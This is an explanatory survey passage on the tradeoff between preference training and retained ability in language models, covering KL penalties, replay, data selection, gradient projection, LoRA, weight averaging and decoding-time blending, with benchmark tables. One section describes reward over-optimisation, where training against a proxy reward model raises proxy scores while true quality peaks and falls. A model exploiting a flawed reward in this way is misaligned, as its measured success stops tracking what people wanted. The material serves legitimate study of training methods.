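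They then set γ to zero and tried to get the same recovery from β alone. With the base model as the reference, they raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times the default. Neither benchmark fully recovered, and the reward score dropped sharply. Using the instruction-tuned model as the reference gave similar results. Raising β probably failed because the penalty applies only to customers' prompts. The sweep used one small model and two benchmarks, but a poor choice of values is unlikely to explain the failure at 100 times the default.

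The KL weight still affected response quality. In another sweep, this time with replay, labelers rated models trained at β = 0 and β = 2 poorly, and rated those trained at about 0.01 to 0.02 highest. The worked example with the flawed reward model also had its best results at an intermediate β.

The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. "PPO" is the model after reinforcement learning without replay. Few-shot prompts include several solved examples before the question, while zero-shot prompts include none.

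| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
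| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without replay, the few-shot score on SQuADv2 fell by 17.8 points. Replay recovered all of that loss and about three quarters of the few-shot losses on DROP and French translation. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the model with replay did better than GPT-3.

The SFT column comes from a separate model that was trained on the human-written responses for 16 epochs. Reinforcement learning did not start from that model, so the gap between the SFT and PPO columns is not a clean measure of what reinforcement learning did.

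### What replay did not fix and what it cost

The largest remaining loss was on DROP without examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.53 and the model with replay scored 15.23. Replay recovered only about 2 of the 14 points that plain PPO had lost. The SFT model had a similar zero-shot score, 15.79, yet it matched GPT-3 when the prompt included solved examples. This suggests that much of the zero-shot loss comes from the form of the answer, since DROP expects a few words and full sentences lower F1. If so, replay was not suited to fixing it, because predicting web pages well does not teach a model to answer briefly. Translation is a clearer case of incomplete recovery because the model remained about 3 BLEU points behind GPT-3 even with 15 example translations in the prompt.

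Replay also restored the base model's uncertainty on Winogender, a test with pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. The score measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the two sentences, with 1 meaning an equal split. Labelers never judged this property, but plain PPO lowered the score from GPT-3's 0.735 to 0.618. PPO with replay scored 0.737.

Replay also restored some unwanted behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models with three prompts on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. With example questions and answers in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model gave truthful and informative answers 75% of the time after plain PPO and 69% with replay. When the prompt also told the model to answer only if certain, the rates were 59% and 32%. Replay did better only when the prompt gave this instruction without examples,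 at 49% against 38%. In the smallest model, replay cut the rate with example questions from 52% to 29%. This is probably because pretraining text contains many of the misconceptions that the benchmark tests, so a model that keeps predicting such text well also keeps a tendency to repeat them.

Replay with eight pretraining examples per episode doubled the training time. With four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during the run. With 32, early experiments gave better human ratings but took several times as long as training without replay. Adding examples at a fixed γ makes the replay term's training signal less noisy without changing the term's weight. Even with replay, finetuning the largest model took under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

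The amount of forgetting also depends on the length of training. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the number of episodes for the smallest model at the default settings, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. A longer run can therefore lose performance that a shorter run with the same γ kept.

Adding replay did not change labelers' preferences much, although the larger models with replay did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

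### Does the KL penalty improve responses or only slow training down?

The human ratings show that some KL penalty helps, but they don't show whether stopping a run earlier would have worked as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) addresses this question using a "gold" reward model in place of people, because reliable measurements would have needed a great many human labels. Models were trained against a second reward model, the proxy, and then scored by the gold model.

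With a KL penalty, models reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but their gold scores at that divergence did not measurably improve. This suggests that the penalty slows a model's movement along the curve of gold score against KL divergence without raising the curve, and that stopping the run earlier would leave the model at much the same point.

The curve itself follows a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, reinforcement learning changes the gold score by

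R = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data it trained on. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain falls back to zero when d is e times larger, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times larger. If quality peaks at a KL of 10, for example, the whole gain has gone by about 74. A run of fixed length with no penalty can easily pass the peak, which may be why labelers disliked InstructGPT at β = 0.

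DPO over-optimises in a similar way, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the same formula fitted win rates for DPO and related methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for response length changed the tradeoff between KL and win rate, but did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

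Early stopping cannot always replace a penalty. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, studied habits that a model picks up from another model's outputs along with the intended skill. In one experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a teacher model's French solutions to school mathematics problems and asked it questions in English. Without a penalty, it answered over 90% of them in French within the first 100 training steps.

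One experiment added a forward-KL penalty towards the original model and varied its timing over three epochs. The French column averages over checkpoints from the whole run, which puts a late-starting penalty at a disadvantage because the average includes checkpoints from before it began.

| Penalty | Replies in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
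| Weight 1 throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Weight 1 in the first epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Weight 1 in the last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying a penalty only in the first epoch kept nearly all the replies in English and preserved most of the gain in mathematics. Applying it throughout training also kept the replies in English but lost about two thirds of that gain. In related experiments, Yanagisawa and colleagues studied models that picked up a teacher's preference for a particular animal. The models had already acquired the preference by the time the validation loss levelled off and training was stopped, usually near the end of the first epoch.

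They also swept a constant weight from 0.0001 to 10 on three models. As the weight came down from its highest values, mathematics accuracy recovered and began to level off before the unwanted preference grew strong, so intermediate weights kept most of the accuracy while the preference stayed weak. These experiments measure habits rather than knowledge, and nobody has shown that an early penalty protects facts or translation equally well. But they do show that a constant weight can work less well than a schedule.

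### The KL weight and variety

The KL weight affects the variety of output more predictably than it affected reading comprehension in InstructGPT, because the penalty acts on the responses whose variety people want to keep. *SuperHF* (2023), which introduced a supervised alternative to RLHF, varied the KL weight from 0 to 0.5. At zero, the model earned its highest rewards but gave very similar responses to different prompts. At 0.35, its responses were about as varied as those of the base LLaMA model, and the reward was only slightly lower. Starting from an instruction-tuned model widened the range of weights that gave both high reward and varied responses.

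Ordinary RLHF shows a similar tradeoff. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that the KL term strongly influences the balance between variety and alignment. In its tests, raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made responses more varied and lowered their reward scores. Raising the sampling temperature during training, which makes the model pick less likely words more often, had a smaller effect on variety. Adding a reward for novelty increased variety at both values of β without lowering the alignment score, so at least part of the loss of variety at a given β is avoidable.

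Whether a penalty helps also depends on the starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety declined continuously during training without a KL penalty. A penalty preserved some of it but reduced accuracy on the training problems. The paper argues that this tradeoff explains conflicting results elsewhere. Staying close to a capable starting model keeps useful alternatives available and can improve performance on new problems, whereas staying close to a weak one mostly preserves its mistakes.

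### A retention penalty in domain finetuning

Most published sweeps of β report reward or variety but not retained knowledge. Some of the most detailed recent numbers on retention come from domain finetuning, which has a similar tradeoff but teaches the model a specialist subject instead of instruction-following.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about financial reports. They first made a teacher by finetuning a copy of the model on the financial data, with a KL penalty towards the original. The original model then generated responses and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on them. The researchers varied the coefficient on the teacher's KL penalty and measured general ability as the average of MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge.

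| Model | Finance accuracy | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.2 | 57.8 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Coefficient 0 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Coefficient 0.05 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| Coefficient 0.1 | 59.5 | 55.0 |
| Coefficient 0.2 | 59.5 | 55.2 |
| Coefficient 0.5 | 58.8 | 55.4 |
| Coefficient 1.0 | 57.6 | 55.7 |

Increasing the penalty weight up to 0.2 improved both the finance and general-ability scores, so there was no tradeoff in that range. Above 0.2, the penalty began to suppress new learning. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the finance score by 1.9 points and raised the general-ability score by only 0.5. Repeated runs of the main methods typically differed by about 0.4 points, so the sweep cannot distinguish 0.1 from 0.2, but the drop in finance at 1.0 is larger than this variation.

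The penalty also accounts for only a small part of the retention. With the coefficient at zero, the general average was 3.8 points higher than after ordinary finetuning, and raising the coefficient to 0.2 added one point. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning through a teacher rather than directly from the financial data. No setting brought the average back to 57.8.

The average also obscures differences between abilities. At a weight of 0.2, the ARC-Challenge score was slightly higher than the starting model's, while the HellaSwag score was 6.3 points lower. A developer who cared mainly about everyday common sense would judge this setting less favourably than someone looking only at the average.

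Li and colleagues describe a case from their medical experiments in which the penalty was too strong. The original model favoured a common but wrong answer to a question about a drug interaction. A coefficient of 1.0 preserved general ability well, but it kept the teacher so close to the original model that neither the teacher nor the student learned to prefer the correct answer.

### Choosing which preferences to train on

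The data can change how much a model forgets at the same β. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured retention as the average score on five benchmarks covering knowledge, science questions, programming, mathematics and following explicit instructions. They measured alignment as how often the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

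Training the Llama model on all the helpfulness pairs at β = 0.1 raised preference accuracy from 61.6% to 65.4% and lowered the general average from 76.9 to 71.5. MMLU, the test closest to factual knowledge, fell by only 2.6 points, while GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell by 8.6. IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell the most, by 9.9 points. Preference training can weaken one kind of instruction-following while moving responses closer to the style people prefer, so the tradeoff is not always between instruction-following and knowledge.

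Training on a random 5% of the pairs gave 84% of the gain in preference accuracy with 39% of the general loss. Fewer pairs meant far fewer updates, so this resembles the quadratic example, where the last part of the movement caused most of the damage. Data-selection results also call for caution for this reason, because training on a small subset will reduce forgetting even if the subset is badly chosen.

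Kim and colleagues did better than random selection at the same size. Their chosen 5% raised preference accuracy to 66.3%, higher than the full dataset did, and kept the general average at 76.0. They avoided three kinds of pair:

- pairs where the starting model already strongly favoured one response,
- pairs whose responses differed greatly in length, and
- pairs whose wording closely resembled the general benchmarks.

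The first kind caused the most forgetting. The researchers divided the data into five equal groups by the strength of existing preferences and trained a separate model on each. Training on the group with the weakest preferences lowered general ability by 0.08 points. Training on the group with the strongest lowered it by 3.48 points and also taught the model less. Since the groups were the same size, the number of updates cannot explain the difference in forgetting. The third measure had little effect on forgetting, but pairs that resembled the benchmarks taught the model less about people's preferences.

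For harmlessness, the advantage over random selection was smaller in retention. The Llama model lost 0.93 points with the chosen pairs and 1.08 with random ones, but it learned the preferences considerably better with the chosen pairs.

In experiments that varied β from 0.01 to 0.5, lower values generally favoured preference learning and higher values favoured retention, as theory predicts. The researchers' selected data gave a better tradeoff than the other selections across the range, and 0.1 was a good middle setting. However, the alignment score only tests whether a model ranks two existing responses correctly, and a model can improve at this without writing better responses.

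### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

A penalty discourages all movement away from the reference, even when it does no harm. Gradient projection instead removes only the part of each update that would damage selected abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used gradient projection to train models to handle harmful requests safely.

At intervals, they compute the gradient of the loss on small samples of general data, such as examples of helpful and truthful answers. Each gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to change that loss fastest. They convert these gradients into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length one, and replace the safety gradient g with

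g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂ − …

Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the one protected direction is (1, 0). Removing the gradient's component along the protected direction leaves (0, 4). A small enough step along (0, 4) barely changes the loss on the protected sample. Larger steps can still increase that loss because it is not linear, and the protected directions go out of date as the model changes.

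Sun and colleagues compared projection with two other remedies on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that received supervised safety training and then DPO. One remedy mixed in as many general chat examples as safety examples. The other was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the original ones. In the table, StrongReject measures how safely the model handles harmful requests, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

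| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| No remedy | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| General chat data | 73.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

Projection kept the safety gain and nearly all the ability to follow explicit instructions, but MMLU was lower than with no remedy. The reported average gain rose from 34.0% to 42.7%, but SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. The figure averages relative changes on ten benchmarks, and SimpleQA's starting score was only 3.3, so its rise from 0.5 to 3.0 counts heavily. The recovery on IFEval is therefore more convincing than the rise in the average.

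Mixing in chat data worked less well than replay had in InstructGPT. It restored the SimpleQA score but lost almost half of the safety gain on StrongReject, and the MMLU score still fell. The added examples were instructions with helpful answers rather than pretraining text, so they may have conflicted directly with the safety training on how to respond to a request. They also slowed supervised training to about four hours, compared with three for projection and under two with no remedy.

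Projection has no penalty weight, but some of its settings play a similar role. In the DPO experiments, refreshing the protected directions every two steps instead of every five improved the StrongReject score from 72.6 to 80.6 but lowered the IFEval score from 63.4 to 59.9. The choice of samples also affected the SimpleQA score, which was 1.9 when only a direction computed from helpful answers was protected and 3.4 when a direction for truthful answers was added.

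### LoRA as an implicit limit

LoRA restricts how a model's parameters can change instead of penalising the change. For a matrix of parameters W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank, r, is 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A lower rank allows fewer independent directions of change.

LoRA limits the rank of the change to W but not its size. Multiplying every number in B by 10 makes the change ten times larger at the same rank. LoRA can therefore reduce forgetting in one run and fail in another, as Sun and colleagues found with Llama. The model's IFEval score was 67.3 before training. After DPO alone, it was 59.0 with LoRA and 41.2 with full finetuning. After supervised training followed by DPO, it was 16.8 with LoRA and 43.3 with full finetuning.

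In that second case, the LoRA model also scored 10% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often refused or failed to give a valid answer, so it is a poor measure of how much science the model had forgotten. The model that switched to French within 100 steps also used LoRA, at rank 64, so a low-rank update can change behaviour a great deal.

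### Protecting abilities before finetuning

Developers can also act earlier, so that later training does less damage at the same settings. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) added some of the finetuning data to pretraining. This reverses the usual replay method, which adds pretraining text to finetuning.

The researchers trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters first on web text, then on a smaller dataset of instructions or music, and finally on an unrelated dataset, such as chemistry, that caused forgetting. They measured loss on held-out text because models this small score close to chance on many benchmarks.

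In one set of runs, the models were pretrained with different amounts of the music data and then finetuned on music until they stopped improving. At that point they had almost the same loss on music. After further training on chemistry, the models with more music data in pretraining had forgotten less of it, a difference that would not have shown up in a test straight after the music finetuning.

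Because early exposure in those runs also increased the total amount of music data, Feng and colleagues ran a second set with the total fixed. Moving data from the second stage into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately afterwards but better at it after the chemistry training. They retained the most when the data was divided between the two stages. In the broader experiments, which included instruction tuning as the second stage, early exposure also improved the tradeoff with the original web text. Adding replay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) to the second stage gave further gains.

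The models are small, and developers who start from someone else's base model can't change its pretraining. For developers who control both pretraining and finetuning, though, the results suggest that pretraining settles part of the tradeoff before they choose β or γ.

### Low, middle and high settings

The values below are for InstructGPT unless the table names another model. The β values depend on InstructGPT's reward scale, so they do not carry over directly to other models. The compute that the γ term adds to training comes from processing the replay text and does not depend on the value of γ.

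| Setting | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Low β (0) | The fastest movement towards a high reward score | Poor human ratings; very similar responses in SuperHF |
| Middle β (0.01 to 0.02) | The best human ratings | Reading comprehension and translation, unless training includes replay |
| High β (2.0) | Responses closer to the reference model's | A sharp drop in reward and poor human ratings, with reading losses still not fully recovered |
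| No replay (γ = 0) | Higher reward, higher TruthfulQA scores on most measures and half the training time | 18 points on SQuADv2, 7 on DROP and 13 on French translation, all few-shot at 175 billion parameters |
| Middle γ (20 to 30) | Full recovery on SQuADv2 and about three quarters on DROP and translation, few-shot | Some reward, lower TruthfulQA scores on most measures and twice the training time |
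| Higher γ | Reading comprehension stays recovered in the small model | Reward keeps falling, with little change in human ratings over the range tested |

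## Experiments that set the balance after training

Trying a new value of β normally means training the model again, which takes a lot of compute, and reinforcement learning can also fail. When Lin and colleagues used PPO with a KL weight below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its highest reward. Developers can instead mix the models saved before and after a training stage. They still have to test each mixture, but making one takes no further training.

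### Averaging parameters

The simplest mixture averages the two models' parameters. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the earlier model and θ for those of the finetuned one, the averaged model has the parameters

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is the mixing weight. A parameter that finetuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.28 at α = 0.8. The result is a single model of the usual size, so it costs no more to run than either parent. The parents normally need a shared starting point, because in two networks trained separately the same parameter can serve different purposes.

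Averaging the old and new parameters gives a point on the straight line between them. In the earlier quadratic example, the midpoint gave 75% of the gain with 25% of the damage. Real losses may not be quadratic over such a distance, so only experiments can show how well averaging works.

### Averaging compared with other remedies

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with most of the remedies described so far. They started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with a public pretraining corpus, and instruction-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to produce the earlier model, θ₀. They then trained θ₀ to be helpful and harmless, mainly with rejection sampling finetuning. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

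Over ten rounds, the reward score rose from about 5 to nearly 7. Reading comprehension on SQuAD and DROP fell from roughly 17 to 11 F1, and French-to-English translation fell from nearly 30 BLEU to below 10. Common-sense accuracy on ARC, RACE and PIQA rose at first and then fell, but stayed within about a point. The losses in reading and translation may be partly due to a change in the form of the answers.

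The table lists the main alternatives. In the formulas, c is the penalty weight and π_θ(x) is the trained model's output on x. Training subtracts each penalty from the reward.

| Remedy | How it limits change | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses a model from partway through training | After 2, 4, 6 and 8 rounds |
| L1 penalty | c · ‖θ − θ₀‖₁, the sum of the absolute parameter changes | c from 0.04 to 1 |
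| L2 penalty | c · ‖θ − θ₀‖₂, which weights large changes more heavily | c from 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Distillation | c · ‖π_θ(x) − π_θ₀(x)‖², a penalty on changed outputs | c = 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added parameters | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Replay | Adds pretraining text | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the RLHF data |
| KL penalty | Penalises departures from θ₀ on the training prompts | β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with PPO |

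Every remedy reduced both forgetting and the reward. On reading, common sense and translation, averaging gave a better tradeoff than nearly all the other methods that use no pretraining data. Lin and colleagues tested the L1, L2 and distillation penalties while training θ₀ on a fixed set of high-scoring responses collected from an earlier run. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of how these penalties would perform in on-policy training.

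Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. InstructGPT's replay had also worked best on reading. Lin and colleagues suggest that their replay sample contained too little text relevant to some abilities. Their largest replay set had 1.6 billion tokens, four times the 400 million in the RLHF data. By their own token counts, that is about 0.13% of the pretraining corpus, which is more than the 0.01% they estimate elsewhere but still a small sample. Adding it made the training data five times as large.

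The KL comparison covers only PPO and reading comprehension, with full finetuning at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and LoRA at all three weights. A larger weight reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging retained much more reading ability for the same reward. PPO was hard to train. Lin and colleagues kept the best models from three random seeds and restarted runs from a few steps before a collapse. PPO itself may therefore account for some of the KL penalty's poor results.

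Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they found reduced forgetting without lowering the reward. By their formula, this would be a mixture of 20% finetuned model and 80% earlier model. However, the models they plot at α between 0.2 and 0.4 have rewards of about 6.6 to 7.0, close to the fully finetuned model's. The recommended mixture therefore appears to be 80% finetuned model, or α = 0.8 in the notation used here.

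### Different shares for different layers

A model's layers do not all have to be averaged in the same way. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the rest as finetuned. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both reading comprehension and the reward. They found the same pattern after DPO and PPO.

Their explanation starts from a simplified classifier. Suppose two models each rely on n features, of which they share n₀, and each feature fails with some probability. If the tasks are similar, averaging the models multiplies the quantity that determines accuracy by

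√(2n / (n + n₀)).

The factor is 1.41 when the models share no features, 1.15 when they share half, and 1, meaning no gain, when they share all of them. The benefit comes from combining features that are unlikely to fail together. If the tasks have nothing in common, one model's features cannot help with the other's task, and averaging again gives no gain. Averaging should help more in early layers, which Lin and colleagues expect to hold features that many tasks share. The proof covers a one-layer classifier, so it offers an explanation of the result for a deep language model but does not guarantee it.

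They used this idea to design *heterogeneous model averaging*, which gives each block its own mixing weight while holding the average weight fixed. The finetuned model generates responses, and the method keeps about 2,000 high-scoring ones and adjusts the mixing weights to maximise their probability. This requires no data on the abilities developers want to protect.

The method improved on ordinary averaging under rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Three blocks worked better than six or nine. More blocks raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, which suggests that the extra freedom mainly helped the model fit the reward. When Lin and colleagues instead chose each layer's weight using data from reading comprehension, a retention task, the resulting models did poorly on common sense.

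They also applied the method to two released 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-7B-β, which derives from Mistral-7B, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. GPT-4 judged the responses.

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β as released | Zephyr-7B-β averaged by layer | Zephyr-7B-Gemma as released | Zephyr-7B-Gemma averaged by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
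| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the larger improvement in win rate is about ten responses. The GPT-4 comparison also leaves out ordinary averaging, so it cannot show how much the separate weights contributed.

### Calibration and the cost to instruction-following

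Alignment finetuning can also affect calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) measured both calibration and accuracy in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They averaged released instruction-tuned models with their base models, so unlike Lin and colleagues, they included the effects of instruction tuning. The models came from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and had 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

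The experiments measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. A model that is always 93% confident and right 40% of the time has an error of 0.53. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the error rose after alignment finetuning in every model, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others. Higher confidence caused the increase in error. On the science test GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a similar gain in accuracy.

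The next table gives Hu and colleagues' results for mixtures of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma models. MATH contains difficult competition problems, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic behaviour.

| α | MMLU-Pro (%) | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.13 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 43.2 |
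| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.31 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 45.9 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.40 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (finetuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At α = 0.4, the mixture is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent, and its calibration error is less than half the finetuned model's. Hu and colleagues emphasise this kind of result. But the mixture also loses 36 of the 58 points that finetuning added on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

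Larger models gave better compromises. A simple average of the base and finetuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, with 80% of the weight on the finetuned one, scored 50.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 49.4% for the base model and 47.8% for the finetuned one. It also beat both models on GPQA and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. IFEval fell only from 80.6% to 77.6%, and the MMLU-Pro calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.31.

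Other models lost instruction-following much faster. Adding 10% of the base model lowered Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score from 73.0% to 39.2%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen from 71.4% to 56.8%. Hu and colleagues mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line. For the Qwen model at α = 0.7, spherical interpolation scored 55.8% on IFEval, compared with 34.0% for simple averaging. Both scored 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, so a method can do well on knowledge questions and still be unreliable on instructions.

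Safety could also fall quickly. At α = 0.9, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma had lost about two thirds of its ToxiGen gain. All nine Qwen mixtures scored 1 to 2.5 points below their base model on ToxiGen, although Hu and colleagues state that no mixture is less safe than the public base model. They do warn developers to run full safety tests on any mixture before using it.

Averaging also recovered some variety. On NoveltyBench, which measures how many distinct and useful ideas a model produces, intermediate Gemma mixtures were highly useful and more varied than the finetuned model. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in groups of people, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the finetuned one.

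If calibration is the only concern, temperature scaling is a simpler remedy than averaging. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which lowers confidence without changing which answer comes first. Hu and colleagues prefer averaging because temperature scaling cannot raise accuracy and needs labelled examples for each task. However, temperature scaling avoids the large losses on IFEval, and they do not report its calibration scores.

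### Blending predictions

Developers can also combine the two models' predictions without changing either model's parameters. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived a way to do this that approximates training with a different β.

Let π_β be the optimal model for KL weight β. From the solution to the RLHF objective,

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

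so exp(r/β) equals Z · π_β/π_ref. Now replace β with β/λ, where λ is the decoding weight. The reward factor becomes exp(λr/β), which is the old factor raised to the power λ. Substituting gives

π_ref · (π_β/π_ref)^λ = π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ,

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward has dropped out of the formula, so developers need only the two models. At λ = 0 the blend is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the trained one. A λ of 0.5 doubles the effective KL weight, and a λ of 2 halves it.

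The worked example from the theory section confirms the formula. At β = 0.5, the three responses have probabilities of 0.20, 0.52 and 0.28. Blending that model with the reference at λ = 0.25 gives 0.57, 0.34 and 0.09, the same probabilities as training at β = 2.

A real model has far too many possible responses to calculate the constant. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the formula to one token at a time, by averaging the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

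(1 − λ) · (reference logits) + λ · (trained logits).

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only two next tokens are likely. The reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, while the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the tokens' weights are √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73 and √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.20, so "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.79. At λ = 2, the weights are 0.9²/0.6 = 1.35 and 0.1²/0.4 = 0.025, so "Canberra" gets 0.98.

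This is only an approximation because it ignores what comes after the token. The exact formula would also multiply each token's weight by the sum of π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ over every possible continuation. The token-by-token method always treats this sum as 1, which is correct if the two models agree about everything that follows. Otherwise, the true sum is below 1 when λ is between 0 and 1, but above 1 with no upper limit when λ is greater than 1, so the approximation becomes less reliable as λ rises.

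A large λ also amplifies small errors. For example, a stray token might have a probability of one in 100 million under the reference model and one in 100,000 under the trained model, a ratio of 1,000. At λ = 5, that ratio is raised to the fifth power, which multiplies the token's reference probability by 10¹⁵ and gives it a weight of 10 million. The weight of "Canberra" is about 4.6, so the blend would almost always produce the stray token.

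### How well blending imitates retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training models at several values of β and comparing them with blended models. In the first test, a small model summarised news articles and earned a reward only for summaries of a certain length. Blended and retrained models wrote summaries of similar length, and in both cases summary quality fell as the length reward rose.

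Next, they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1 and tried λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to β from 0.2 to 0.01. A larger language model compared summaries of 1,000 posts. Blended and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both sets of results showed that the original penalty had been too strong. For models trained with DPO, blending instead suggested that the penalty should be stronger. On a second measure, whether a model gave preferred summaries higher probabilities than rejected ones, the gap between blended and retrained models grew as λ increased.

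In another experiment, a model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding any claims. In the examples Liu and colleagues give, the model added claims at λ = 0.011 and rewrote the arguments accurately at λ = 2. At λ = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted stray text. Extrapolating the parameters does damage sooner. When Hu and colleagues raised α above 1 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, most scores had already slipped at 1.1. By α = 2, MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen to 11.6% and IFEval to 10.3%.

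The evidence most relevant to retention comes from Zephyr-7B-β, which its developers trained with DPO at β = 0.1. On MT-Bench, blends scored almost as well at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1, so Liu and colleagues retrained the model at the equivalent β of 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, close to the original's 7.37.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 36.5 | 61.4 | 43.6 |
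| DPO at β = 0.1 | 12.7 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPO at β = 0.2 | 30.0 | 61.8 | 54.7 |

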